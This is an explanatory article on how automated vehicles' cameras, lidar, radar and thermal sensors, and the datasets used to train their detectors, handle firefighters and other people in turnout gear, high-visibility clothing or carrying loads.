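# Recognising firefighters and other people in unusual dress or gear for autonomous driving

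## What a driving system must recognise, and why gear matters

Automated vehicles detect people by running data from cameras and other sensors through software trained on labelled examples. They must also detect, and stop in time for, people whose outline, surface or movement differs from that of most pedestrians in those examples. Firefighters are the clearest example, because their turnout gear (protective coat, trousers, boots and helmet) thickens the body, and their breathing apparatus hides the face behind a mask and puts an air cylinder on the back. Many road workers and police officers also look different because they wear high-visibility clothing, which combines fluorescent fabric with retroreflective strips that send headlamp light back towards the vehicle. The same applies to people in costume or rainwear, and to anyone carrying a ladder or pushing a loaded cart.

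Most of the available measurements concern reflective clothing, and most come from driver-assistance braking in ordinary cars. There seems to be no published test of a driving system on firefighters in breathing apparatus. The case below therefore illustrates where errors can arise, and its evidence comes from studies of other people and other machines.

### From the sensors to the brakes

A firefighter in turnout gear and breathing apparatus kneels over a hose at the edge of a traffic lane at night, with her back half turned to the road. A car approaches at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. Its equipment must complete six steps before the car stops for her.

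The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record light, radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves, and lidar does much the same with laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Errors at this step leave data missing or distorted before any software has searched them for a person. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a mobile orchard robot that used lidar to find people in high-visibility vests. Range measurements from the reflective strips were often missing, so the developers had to estimate a vest's position from the points around its strips. Firefighters' coats also have reflective strips, but results from an orchard robot with one model of lidar are weak evidence about a car on a road.

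The next step is detection, which means finding whether an object is present and where it is. A typical detector draws a box around each candidate and gives it a confidence score, and the software discards candidates that score too low. It can miss a person who is there or report one who is not (a false positive). *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often several pedestrian detectors, all trained on the same collection of street images, missed people when particular joints were out of view. Hiding the knees, ankles and hips reduced detection most, with an average gap in detection rate of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. These lower joints were typically hidden because the pedestrian was behind a parked vehicle. A firefighter kneeling with her legs folded under a heavy coat may be missed for a similar reason, since the part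 of the body these detectors most depend on is largely hidden.

Classification assigns the detected object to a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Many detectors do this in the same pass as detection, but a classification error means that the system has found the object and put it in the wrong category. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman asks whether a vehicle would register a student at a street corner as a pedestrian or a stop sign if the student's T-shirt had a large stop sign printed on it. Similarly, a person crouching beside a line of cones in gear with bright horizontal bands might be classified as another cone.

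Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that the software can treat them as a single object with a position and a speed. If drifting smoke causes the detector to lose a firefighter in some frames, the software may repeatedly treat her as a new object with no history. If a colleague crouches beside her, it may merge the two of them into one track.

From the track and the category, the software then predicts where the object will be over the next few seconds. Pedestrians mostly walk in the direction they face, but a firefighter may stand up and step backwards into the lane, dragging the hose while watching the fire. Predictions can also go wrong when a person's motion doesn't match their posture. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists the example of a standing pedestrian who travels at 20 mph, as a person on an electric scooter might.

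In the last step, the software compares the predicted positions with the car's path and decides whether to brake and how hard. Even when every earlier step has gone well, it can brake too gently or wait too long for more certainty. The car travels 14 metres for each second the software waits. The software can also brake hard when nobody is there, which exposes the car to a collision from behind.

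Some vehicles don't have separate software for each of these six steps. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Janai, Güney and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the field, treats recognition, tracking and scene understanding as distinct problems, but it also describes a car in which one neural network predicted the vehicle's controls directly from camera images. In such an "end-to-end" system, the steps are still useful as a list of what has to be achieved, but they are much harder to inspect individually.

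### Missed, mislabelled or misjudged

All these errors lead to one of three outcomes for the firefighter. The system may fail to detect her, detect her as something else, or recognise her as a person but predict her next movement wrongly.

Failing to detect a person at all is usually the worst error. The later steps receive no information about the person, so the car continues as if the lane were empty unless another sensor detects them or a human driver intervenes.

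A wrong label is harder to judge because its consequences depend on which label it is. Labelling the firefighter a "pedestrian" may not affect braking, since the car should stop for either one in its path. But the car loses information it needs to interpret a hose across the road or a raised hand ordering traffic to stay back. Koopman's comparison of two stop signs shows why this matters. When a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed sign, a vehicle should stop, let the person cross, and go. When a construction worker holds the sign on a loose pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, and high-visibility clothing is one of the few clues that distinguish them.

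Now suppose the software labels the firefighter a "traffic barrier". If it treats her as fixed in place, it may plan a path close beside her at a speed suited to passing a barrier, leaving no margin if she steps back. If she is directly in the lane, a vehicle that must avoid every obstacle should still stop or steer round her, so the error is not always dangerous. In a car whose emergency braking responds only to particular categories, it could be as bad as not detecting her at all. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires automatic emergency braking to respond to a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. It does not require a response to barriers.

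Misjudged movement needs a different remedy from the other two outcomes. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) discuss a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car. They argue that the difficulty lies in how the vehicle behaves, since the perception software has encountered both pedestrians and parked cars before. The missing information has to come from the preceding moments or from prior knowledge, such as the knowledge that makes drivers slow down beside parked cars in case a child appears. By the same reasoning, more photographs of firefighters would help a car detect the firefighter with the hose but would do little to help it predict that she is about to step backwards.

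### Driver assistance and driverless vehicles

Two kinds of vehicle could be approaching the firefighter, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The first is an ordinary car with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), a driver-assistance function that predicts collisions with pedestrians and brakes to prevent or soften them when the driver has not braked enough. According to NHTSA, the system warns the driver, applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. The sensors are typically cameras and radar, according to Jacob's *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. The driver remains responsible for the driving throughout, so an attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

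PAEB is already common. NHTSA's administrator said in November 2026 that automatic emergency braking was standard on almost all light-duty vehicles, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The federal performance standard requires vehicles to avoid pedestrians in tests in the dark, where 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths occur, but major manufacturers do not have to comply until September 2029. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light. A firefighter at night is therefore in conditions where NHTSA considers these systems weakest, regardless of what she is wearing.

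A driverless vehicle does all the driving, with no person on board ready to take over. It has to choose its speed and clearance from people long before an emergency, and it has to understand closed roads and hand signals. It generally carries more sensors. Janai and colleagues list cameras, radar and lidar on the cars of Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), although not every developer uses lidar. The companies that build and run the vehicle are responsible for it. When NHTSA (2026) wrote in July about driverless vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, it addressed the developers and operators.

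Koopman describes current robotaxis as a hybrid in which a remote assistant helps when the computer cannot resolve a situation. But he estimates that the assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a scene, and the approaching car covers 140 metres in ten seconds. The car therefore has to recognise that something is odd and slow down by itself before remote help can be of any use to the firefighter.

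Results from one kind of vehicle therefore provide only limited direct evidence about the other. When a car strikes a dummy in a PAEB track test, the failure may lie in the sensors, the detector or a braking rule that waits until the last moment to avoid annoying drivers with false alarms. A driverless vehicle may have a lidar that detects what the camera missed, and it may already have slowed for the flashing lights. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, suggests that such clothing may hide people from automatic braking, but it does not show that a robotaxi would miss them. An equal miss rate would be more serious in a driverless vehicle, however, because there is no driver to make up for a miss. If bright strips spoil the image in one car's camera, they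 may do the same in others, so those cameras should be tested too.

### Familiar people with unfamiliar attributes

A detector that correctly finds thousands of pedestrians can still fail to recognise a person in a yellow coat, because it learns from examples rather than from a written rule for what a person looks like. Engineers supply images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its output agrees with the marks. The detector can use any pattern that separates pedestrians from background in those images, including accidental ones. If yellow occurs in the training images only on road signs, the detector learns to treat yellow as evidence for a road sign.

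Koopman reports that his team found this type of failure in an early perception system. It had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A 2020 magazine article from the simulation-software company Ansys describes a system that reliably detected pedestrians along a city street but missed a worker at a construction site because its training data contained nothing like the worker's neon yellow vest. The article concerns the work of Edge Case, a company Koopman co-founded, so the two accounts may well describe the same finding. Neither gives a miss rate, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is in current systems.

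Engineers often call such situations "edge cases". Although the phrase ordinarily suggests something rare, Koopman defines an edge case as something that the training data cover insufficiently or not at all, however often it occurs on the road. High-visibility vests are an everyday sight, yet they are an edge case for a system whose developers avoided construction zones when they collected data. In its July letter, NHTSA insisted that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". It called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning a hazard that arises because the designed capability falls short even though no part has failed. This is compatible with Koopman's definition, because emergency scenes can be frequent in a city and still scarce in a training set.

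Schmidt and colleagues put nearly the same idea into mathematics, under the name "corner case". Let x be what the sensor records and y its correct label, and let P be the distribution of such pairs in the training data. A new observation is a corner case when

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

that is, when the training data hold practically nothing like that pairing of appearance and label. They then distinguish new objects within a familiar scene, which can include unknown variants of known categories, from changes that affect the whole recording, such as fog. The firefighter fits the general definition well and the finer division rather badly. She is a local novelty, but their formula for new objects also requires the label itself to be almost absent from the data, and if her label is simply "pedestrian", it is among the commonest there. At a smoky fire the whole scene may be unfamiliar as well.

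By this definition, a corner case stops being one once the training set includes suitable examples. Koopman is less hopeful, because he thinks the supply of rare combinations is practically endless and that retraining sometimes fails to correct the behaviour it targets. He adds that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident on inputs they have not learned, so their confidence scores may not reveal the problem. Carlson, whom Tech Brew (2026) quotes on the limits of training data, concludes that vehicles need some ability to cope with situations they have never encountered. One candidate is class-independent obstacle detection, which registers that something is in the road without identifying it. It could stop the car for a firefighter whom the classifier has mistaken for a barrier if she is already in the car's path, but it could not predict that she is about to step into that path.

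## How clothing, equipment and loads change what sensors record

Cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras each measure a different physical quantity, so a coat or ladder that helps one sensor can interfere with another. Researchers have measured some of these effects on people in high-visibility vests, and others on related things such as road signs, reflective tape and fog. The effects of turnout gear and breathing apparatus mostly have to be inferred from physics.

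### Cameras

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel during a short exposure. It emits no light, so at night it depends on headlamps and street lighting. The image records colour and fine detail but not distance, which the software has to work out.

Breathing apparatus hides the face and adds a hump that makes a person look much thicker from the side. A bulky coat hides the waist and closes the gap between the arms and the body. How much each change affects a detector is uncertain. The comparison of hidden joints in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* suggests that a mask does less harm than a coat that hides the hips and knees. But in that comparison, parked vehicles hid those joints completely, whereas trousers cover the legs but roughly keep their shape.

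Loads and postures alter the outline further. A large box hides the chest and arms of the person carrying it, and a ladder on the shoulder adds a long straight edge like those detectors usually find on fences or scaffolding. Kneeling roughly halves the height of the figure, and crawling makes it horizontal. These effects are all inferred from geometry. By contrast, the camera records an unfamiliar coat colour correctly, and the error arises in the trained software.

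Retroreflective strips return headlamp light in a narrow cone around the lamp, which makes them visible to the driver but can also saturate a camera. The camera behind the windscreen is close enough to the lamp to receive much of this light, and detail is lost wherever the light exceeds the maximum a pixel can record. An exposure long enough to show a dark coat will saturate the strips, and some of their light will scatter inside the lens onto neighbouring pixels. A short exposure keeps the strips sharp but leaves the coat almost black. In both cases, the detector may receive an image of separate bright bars instead of a recognisable body.

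This account of the strips is an inference, partly supported by measurements of sun glare. Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) explain in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* that direct sun saturates pixels and makes objects harder to tell apart. They cite research in which sun glare led vision software to produce false positives at a rate of up to 16 percent. The strips are far dimmer than the sun, so this figure does not estimate the false-positive rate for firefighters.

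Safety + Health Magazine quotes David Kidd, who wrote the IIHS study, as saying that moving strips on the limbs help drivers recognise a walking person but "probably confounded" the sensors of the cars he tested on a track. This remains uncertain because a braking test does not isolate the sensors from the rest of the system. Strips don't defeat every system. AASHTO Journal reports that night tests of high-visibility clothing by the US motoring organisation AAA gave results ranging from improved avoidance to a complete loss of detection. According to CarExpert, IIHS wants further research on the clothing of road crews and emergency workers.

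A fire engine's flashing lights make exposure harder to set, because an exposure set during a flash may leave the next frame too dark, and one set between flashes may leave it too bright. Many cameras also read their rows of pixels one after another, so a very short flash can brighten only a band of the image. A firefighter standing in front of the engine becomes a dark shape against the lights. Her reflective strips don't help much, because they send the engine's light back to the engine and look bright to an approaching car only when its own headlamps reach them. These effects, too, are inferred from how cameras and retroreflectors work.

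### Lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its return. If the pulse comes back after a time t, the distance to the object is

d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A pulse takes 0.2 microseconds to travel to an object 30 metres away and back. Most lidars also record the strength of the return.

Reflective strips make lidar returns much stronger. Dudzik, Roschani and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Simulation of Automotive LiDAR*, put road retroreflectors at about a thousand times the brightness of matt surfaces. Such strong returns cause blooming, which makes a reflector appear larger than it is.

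Some of the blooming comes from the faint edges of the laser beam. Dudzik and colleagues measured the beam of one automotive lidar by pointing it at a screen covered in the reflective tape used on trucks. The faint edges extended over about 3 degrees, six times the width of the beam's bright core. When the core passes beside a reflective strip, the faint edge can still hit the strip and return enough light for the lidar to record a point. The lidar places that point in the direction of the core, where there is nothing. At 20 metres, a beam this wide could add up to about half a metre to each side of a strip. This estimate assumes that strips on clothing reflect as much light as the truck tape, but they may reflect less.

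Blooming also arises inside the receiver, especially in newer lidars that place a dense array of detectors behind one shared lens. Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, studied how light from a bright return bounces between the lens and the array and lands on the wrong pixels. In simplified form, their model is

y(u, t) = Σ a(u, u′) x(u′, t) + noise.

Here x(u′, t) is the light that should arrive at pixel u′ at time t, a(u, u′) is the fraction of it that ends up at pixel u, and y(u, t) is the light pixel u receives. The stray light takes almost no extra time to arrive, so the false points appear at the same distance as the reflector. A firefighter's reflective strips could therefore surround her with a false surface at her distance that could hide a colleague in a dark coat beside her.

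Gump and colleagues tested a similar case in a laboratory. They placed a black mannequin, representing a child crossing the road, at the same distance as a reflective stop sign and a traffic drum. In another scene, a person wore a high-visibility vest. Their software used a calibration of the lidar to predict how much stray light each return should contain. It gave a return high confidence only when the detector counted more photons than predicted. This removed much of the glare but kept the mannequin and the person in the vest. They have not yet tested the method in outdoor traffic. They also warn that dust, condensation or scratches on the lens may spoil the calibration; dust and condensation are both likely near a fire.

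Older lidars largely avoided the problem by design. The Velodyne HDL-64E, for example, had two groups of detectors with separate optics and switched on only one detector in each group at a time. Gump and colleagues note that widely used driving datasets come from these older lidars and contain little glare. A good score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that an object-detection model can handle strips in data from a newer lidar.

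Very strong returns can also saturate the detectors. In lidars that count single photons, each detector stops working for a few nanoseconds after it registers a photon, so it misses others from the same strip that arrive just after. *VisionSIM* (2026) reports measurements of a reflective stop sign, made with the same model of lidar that Gump and colleagues used, in which this "pile-up" shifted the measured distance and lowered the recorded strength. The reflector appears slightly nearer than it is because the early photons dominate.

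Two experiments suggest that, depending on the lidar, the reflective material on a vest can either be missing from the data or be the only part of a person that is recorded. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, the reflective strips were often the part of the person for which the orchard robot's lidar gave no distance reading. *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Arora, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) used a different lidar to record 17 people working beside a robot arm. Dark clothing left holes in the data even at close range, and when one participant wore a reflective vest over black cotton, the lidar recorded only the points on the vest. Arora and colleagues concluded that workers should wear reflective vests and helmets to reduce such gaps.

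A black turnout coat with reflective bands could produce the same pattern as the vest over black cotton. This inference from a similar garment is weak, because fabric that looks black may still reflect the infrared light that most lidars use.

The orchard developers turned the strength of the strips to their advantage. Their lidar reserved its highest strength values for retroreflectors, so a simple threshold could find the vests. The robot stopped in all 50 of their initial trials, and over 20,000 frames from the orchard produced no false detection. But the method only worked nearby. A strip of width w is sure to catch at least half of a beam only within the distance

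r = w / (2 tan(α/2)),

where α is the angle between neighbouring beams. For 5-centimetre strips and beams 0.8 degrees apart, r is about 3.6 metres. In a test on 863 examples of people in vests, the detection rate dropped beyond about that distance. Beams 0.1 degrees apart would extend it to about 29 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in two seconds.

Similar geometry shows that kneeling reduces the number of lidar points that land on a person. The orchard lidar scanned in 16 layers, 2 degrees apart, and only five could cross a 1.7-metre person standing 10 metres away. Two or three would cross a person kneeling at a height of 0.9 metres. Even the person who labelled the orchard data could hardly recognise standing people in a single frame at that distance. Lidars on driverless cars usually have far more layers, so the difficulty begins further away, but kneeling still removes about half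 the points.

Bright strips can also resemble other equipment. *LiDAR and Camera Detection Fusion* (2018) describes an industrial vehicle that used lidar to find reflective beacons marking places to avoid. Workers' vests also gave bright returns, so the developers trained a classifier to separate the tall, thin beacons from wider objects. A road vehicle may face the same task when a firefighter kneels among reflective cones. A draft ISO test standard includes blooming and ghost points among the lidar characteristics to measure, which should at least make sensors easier to compare.

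### Radar

A car radar typically emits radio waves at about 77 GHz, with a wavelength of roughly 4 millimetres. It measures distance from the delay of the echo and speed from the frequency shift a moving object causes. Engineers express the strength of an object's echo as its radar cross-section, the size of an idealised target that would return an equally strong echo.

Radar measurements of people without special gear provide a starting point. *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (2019) compared simulated echoes from a moving person with measurements at 77 GHz. *Frequency-responsive RCS characteristics and scaling implications for ISAC development* (2025) mapped a pedestrian's echo from many directions, but at about 10 to 14 and 26 to 30 GHz, well below the usual band for car radar.

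The nearest guide to how carried metal affects radar is a model of a bicycle. *Doppler-Resilient 802.11ad-Based Ultra-Short Range Automotive Joint Radar-Communications System* (2019) represented a pedestrian's torso, arms and legs as ellipsoids, the head as a sphere and a bicycle frame as nine metal cylinders. It also accounted for shadowing, in which one part of the target blocks radar waves from reaching another.

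An air cylinder and a ladder have similar shapes to that frame, so the same reasoning suggests how they would reflect radar. A smooth cylinder returns a strong echo when radar waves hit its side at a right angle, and a much weaker one when it is tilted. It could therefore make a firefighter easier to detect from behind when she stands upright, but add little when she bends over a hose. From the front, her body would block it. A metal ladder reflects from many rungs and extends well beyond the person carrying it, so the radar may report several objects, or a single object at one end of the ladder, away from the person. A metal box would hide part of the body and add its own echo.

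Clothing should affect radar less. Dry cloth lets most millimetre waves through, which is why airport body scanners use them, although a coat soaked by a hose would absorb and reflect more. The glass beads or tiny prisms in retroreflective strips return light, but they are generally too small to do the same with radar waves 4 millimetres long. These are also inferences from physics.

Posture may be a bigger problem than gear. A walking person's arms and legs swing at a range of speeds, which helps radar software distinguish the person from a post. A firefighter who is kneeling motionless produces almost no such range, so her radar echo may look much like that of a drain cover or a kerb.

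### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, so it needs no headlamps. The power that each square metre of a surface emits is

M = εσT⁴,

where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant and ε is the emissivity, which is close to 1 for skin and most cloth. Suppose a wall is at 10 °C, a bare face at 33 °C and the outside of an insulated coat at 14 °C. The face emits about 37 percent more than the wall, but the coat emits only about 6 percent more. The temperatures are assumptions, but the direction of the effect is reliable, because insulation keeps body heat away from the outer surface. The mask also covers the face, usually the warmest exposed part of the body. Air cylinders, ladders and boxes stay near the temperature of their surroundings, and a box can hide the warm body behind it.

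Heat from a fire can reverse this contrast. After several minutes near flames, the outside of the coat may be hotter than the road, and the firefighter will appear bright. The contrast almost disappears when the warming coat reaches the same temperature as the road. Flames behind her can also reduce the contrast, because the camera has a limited number of grey levels to cover the whole range of temperatures. If the fire takes up the top of that range, the coat and the road may appear in nearly the same shade. She may still be visible as a dark outline against the flames, but a detector trained on bright people in front of cooler backgrounds could miss her. These are inferences from the physics of heat radiation and still need testing on people in turnout gear.

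Thermal images are often hard to interpret even without a fire. *Integrating Deep Learning and Augmented Reality to Enhance Situational Awareness* (2021), a paper on equipment for firefighters, notes that thermal cameras work in total darkness but typically have far lower resolution and image quality than ordinary cameras. A distant, kneeling person may therefore occupy only a few pixels.

### Smoke and water spray

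Smoke can hide a person from cameras and lidar at the same time. *A Deep Learning Framework for Detection of Targets in Thermal Images* (2019) notes that heavy smoke and poor lighting at active fires make colour images hard to classify. In *See Through Smoke* (2019), a robot mapped a corridor filled by a smoke machine. Even at the lightest of three smoke levels, its lidar detected objects that did not exist and missed real ones. Its colour and depth cameras also failed, but a map built from millimetre-wave radar remained accurate at all three levels. This shows that radar waves pass through smoke, but because the task was to map a corridor, it does not show that software could find a person in the echoes.

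An outdoor experiment in *AF-RLIO* (2025) supports this. A wheeled robot drove through dense artificial smoke that greatly shortened the range of its lidar. A method that estimated the robot's position from lidar and motion sensors failed immediately, while methods that included radar tracked it reasonably well. Both experiments used artificial smoke, which lacks the heat and soot of a real fire.

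Software can filter some of the smoke out of lidar data. According to *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023), airborne particles tend to give weak returns, so a filter can use signal strength to identify them. But dark clothing also gives weak returns, so a filter that relies too heavily on signal strength might delete a firefighter's coat along with the smoke, though it would probably keep the coat's reflective strips.

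Fog is a rough comparison for spray from a hose, since both fill the air with droplets. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) found that droplets close to the car reflected the laser and surrounded the sensor with a cloud of false points. Removing those points greatly reduced the effective resolution, and the fog also reduced the maximum range. Spray has larger drops and covers a smaller area, so a burst across the road may look more like a solid object. Spray can also wet the sensor.

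Thermal cameras can often record through smoke that blocks visible light because they use longer wavelengths. Truong, Do and Le propose combining thermal and infrared images, then using a small neural network to detect people in them (*Real-time Human Detection in Fire Scenarios using Infrared and Thermal Imaging Fusion*, 2023). But hot smoke also emits radiation, so thermal cameras may have less of an advantage close to the fire.

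### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Cummings and colleagues note that some cars, such as Teslas, rely on cameras alone. Supporters of this design argue that people drive by eye on roads built for eyesight, and that a second kind of sensor adds contradictory readings that the software must resolve.

Some evidence suggests that extra data can do harm. In *AF-RLIO*, methods that always included radar lost accuracy where there was no smoke, because radar errors affected the result. The orchard developers compared one network trained on lidar distances with another that also received signal strength. Adding signal strength reduced false positives from 101 to 11 but raised the number of missed people from 77 to 126. Each network also found people the other missed, so the developers suggested using both outputs. Both networks used data from a single lidar, so the comparison is only a partial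 guide to combining different sensors.

Supporters of using several sensors reply that a lidar or radar echo shows that something is in the road even if the software cannot recognise it. Camera software can also estimate which parts of the road are occupied, but it must infer distance from the image, and smoke or overexposed reflective strips may remove the detail it needs. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), a review of earlier research, reports that lighting affects lidar detection of reflective signs and other traffic devices less than it affects camera detection. *Work Zone Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that combining lidar and cameras balanced the accuracy of lidar with the longer range of cameras. Those results concern signs and work zones, but combining the sensors could also help detect a worker in dark clothing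 at night.

A second sensor helps most when it fails under different conditions from the first, but cameras and lidar share some failures. At night, retroreflective strips can overload both by reflecting the car's headlights into the camera and the lidar's laser light back into the lidar. Smoke also blocks both. Radar has neither problem, so it seems the more useful addition to a camera near a fire, although it gives a coarser picture and may not distinguish a motionless person from the surrounding road. In clear air, lidar is more useful because it can give the position and rough shape of someone the camera has failed to recognise.

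Whether sensors can check each other also depends on the software. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* warns that a network which merges all the sensor data leaves no separate channels to compare, so one fault can affect the whole result. Separate detectors avoid this, but someone must then decide what the car should do when only one of them detects a person.

Better sensing doesn't guarantee a better response. In an earlier experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe, a car approached an orange cone in a mock construction zone. In many trials, it detected and correctly labelled the cone but did nothing to avoid it.

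## Labelling and collecting examples of people in gear

Someone has to draw a box around a firefighter in a recording and assign the box to a category before the recording can help train a detector. These labels also determine whether developers can later find every firefighter in their data and count how many the detector missed.

### Which people have their own class

Driving companies publish little about the data they use to train their vehicles. Three public research datasets have documented labels, but none has a class for firefighters.

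nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, divides people most finely. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card for the collection, lists 23 classes, seven of them for pedestrians. The last column below shows the category each class becomes in the dataset's detection challenge, according to *nuScenes* (2020), the supplement to the paper that introduced the dataset.

| Class | Labelled boxes | Category in the challenge |
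|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | None |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | None |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | None |

These are counts of boxes, and one person usually accounts for many. Annotators labelled two frames per second in 20-second scenes, so an officer in view for a whole scene would add about 40 boxes. The 727 police boxes could therefore show fewer than 20 officers. Ambulances have only 49 boxes, and there is no class for fire engines.

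The dataset's developers merged similar classes for the challenge and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. They merged construction workers and police officers into the pedestrian class. MMDetection3D's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.nuscenes_dataset*, part of a software library for training 3D detectors, makes the same substitution, so a detector trained with it does not learn to distinguish construction workers from other pedestrians. The wheelchair class has no category in the challenge. If training software deletes its boxes, people in wheelchairs remain in the recordings without labels, and training counts a correct detection of them as an error. The same could happen with a rare class for firefighters.

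The Waymo Open Dataset has far more pedestrians but only one class for them, so its labels don't distinguish police officers from other pedestrians. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) counted 2.8 million lidar boxes belonging to about 23,000 tracked pedestrians. About a tenth of the training and validation scenes were recorded at night. Waymo's current documentation, *Perception*, still lists a single pedestrian class, but it describes labels for 14 points on the body, including the hips, knees and ankles. On a firefighter in a heavy coat, an annotator would have to guess where some of those points are.

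Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) set out to include more rare objects in *Argoverse 2*. They picked scenes by hand and used 30 categories, 26 of which have at least 6,000 boxes each. The public category list includes "official signaler", a person directing traffic, but the standard evaluation leaves out this category and three others. They labelled only objects within five metres of the mapped driving area, so a firefighter further back on a lawn would have no label.

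The earlier *Argoverse* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle. By that definition, a firefighter standing in the road is a pedestrian whatever she is wearing, but a colleague riding on the outside step of the fire engine is not.

Firefighters may still appear in these datasets under a general label, but probably not many, because the original releases of all three total only about 16 hours of labelled driving. Companies train on much more. *STELLAR* (2026) describes detectors trained on over 50 million driving examples, but also calls the cost of collecting and labelling data at massive scale prohibitive.

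Masks may be less of a problem for detectors trained on the released images from nuScenes or Argoverse 2. Faces in both datasets are blurred for privacy, so a detector can learn little from facial detail.

### One person class or several

The simplest policy is to put everyone on foot in one class. The detector can then use what it has learned from ordinary pedestrians to recognise firefighters, since most pedestrians share their basic shape. A separate class for firefighters would start with only the few examples developers could find, and a handful of people is too few to teach the detector what firefighters in general look like.

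Separate classes can also cause a miss if the software considers each class's score in isolation. Suppose a detector must choose one class for each object, and it gives the kneeling firefighter a probability of 0.40 for "firefighter", 0.30 for "pedestrian", 0.15 for "construction worker" and 0.15 for "traffic cone". With a threshold of 0.5, no class passes and the software discards the detection. But the total probability that the object is a person is

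P(person) = 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85,

which is well above the threshold. Adding the scores of all the person classes before applying the threshold avoids the miss. The sum makes sense only when the classes exclude one another. Many detectors score each class independently, and these need a separate output for "person" instead.

Fine labels are useful for checking the detector. If one pedestrian in a thousand is a firefighter, a detector that finds everyone else and misses every firefighter has an overall miss rate of only 0.1 percent. Without a label for firefighters, its developers can't easily notice the problem. Fine labels can also help with behaviour, as in Koopman's comparison of two stop signs.

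The best scheme for people in gear seems to be to label each one as a person and record the gear as attributes. The detector can then learn from every person, and developers can still search for the unusual ones. nuScenes already records posture this way, with 13,939 boxes marked as sitting or lying down. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, designed its OpenLABEL format to hold nested attributes and relationships between objects. The attributes should describe what is visible, such as a helmet, reflective strips or a covered face, because an annotator may have to guess whether a small, dark figure is a firefighter but can often see bright bands on its sleeves.

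### Where the person ends and the load begins

Annotators must also decide whether a carried object belongs inside the person's box. The nuScenes instructions include carried bags, umbrellas and tools in the box. Waymo's labelling rules exclude objects larger than 2 metres and any bicycle or shopping cart the person is pushing.

These rules give very different boxes for a firefighter with a ladder on her shoulder. From the side, her body might be 0.6 metres wide and the ladder 3 metres long. Developers often compare a detection with a label by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). If both boxes have the same height, a detection that fits tightly around her body, compared with a label that includes the ladder, scores

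IoU = 0.6 / 3 = 0.2.

A common minimum overlap between the detected and labelled boxes for pedestrians is 0.5, so the scoring software would count the person carrying the ladder as missed even though the detector had found her. The nuScenes challenge instead compares the positions of the boxes' centres, which largely avoids this problem when the ladder is balanced evenly on her shoulder.

If the box around a firefighter leaves out the ladder they are carrying, the car may plan a path that clears the firefighter but hits the end of the ladder. A box that includes the ladder is mostly empty air, and the detector may learn to treat ladders as parts of people.

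Labelling two linked objects avoids both problems. *Pedestrians With Objects* (Bagwell, Das and O'Neal, 2021), a patent application from the robotaxi developer Zoox, describes software that detects a pedestrian and then determines whether a second object, such as a cart or umbrella, belongs with them. The car can then leave room for both and predict that they will move together. The object also helps predict how the person will move, since someone pushing a stroller can't easily step up a kerb. A patent application doesn't show that Zoox's vehicles use the method or that it works well.

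Public datasets only partly cover the objects that people handle. nuScenes has 24,605 boxes for things that people push or pull, but its detection challenge leaves them out. Waymo's pixel-level image labels include a "Pedestrian Object" category. For firefighters, a sensible rule would be to include the helmet and air cylinder in the person's box, because they move with the body, and to label ladders and hoses separately.

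### Finding and staging real examples

Developers can look for people in unusual gear in recordings their vehicles have already made. Running an existing detector over the recordings and keeping everything it reports as a firefighter mostly returns firefighters it can already recognise. Developers are more likely to find the ones it misses by searching for flashing lights, comparing the vehicles' routes with records of fire calls, or looking for places where lidar detected an obstacle and the camera software reported nothing. People would then check and label the results.

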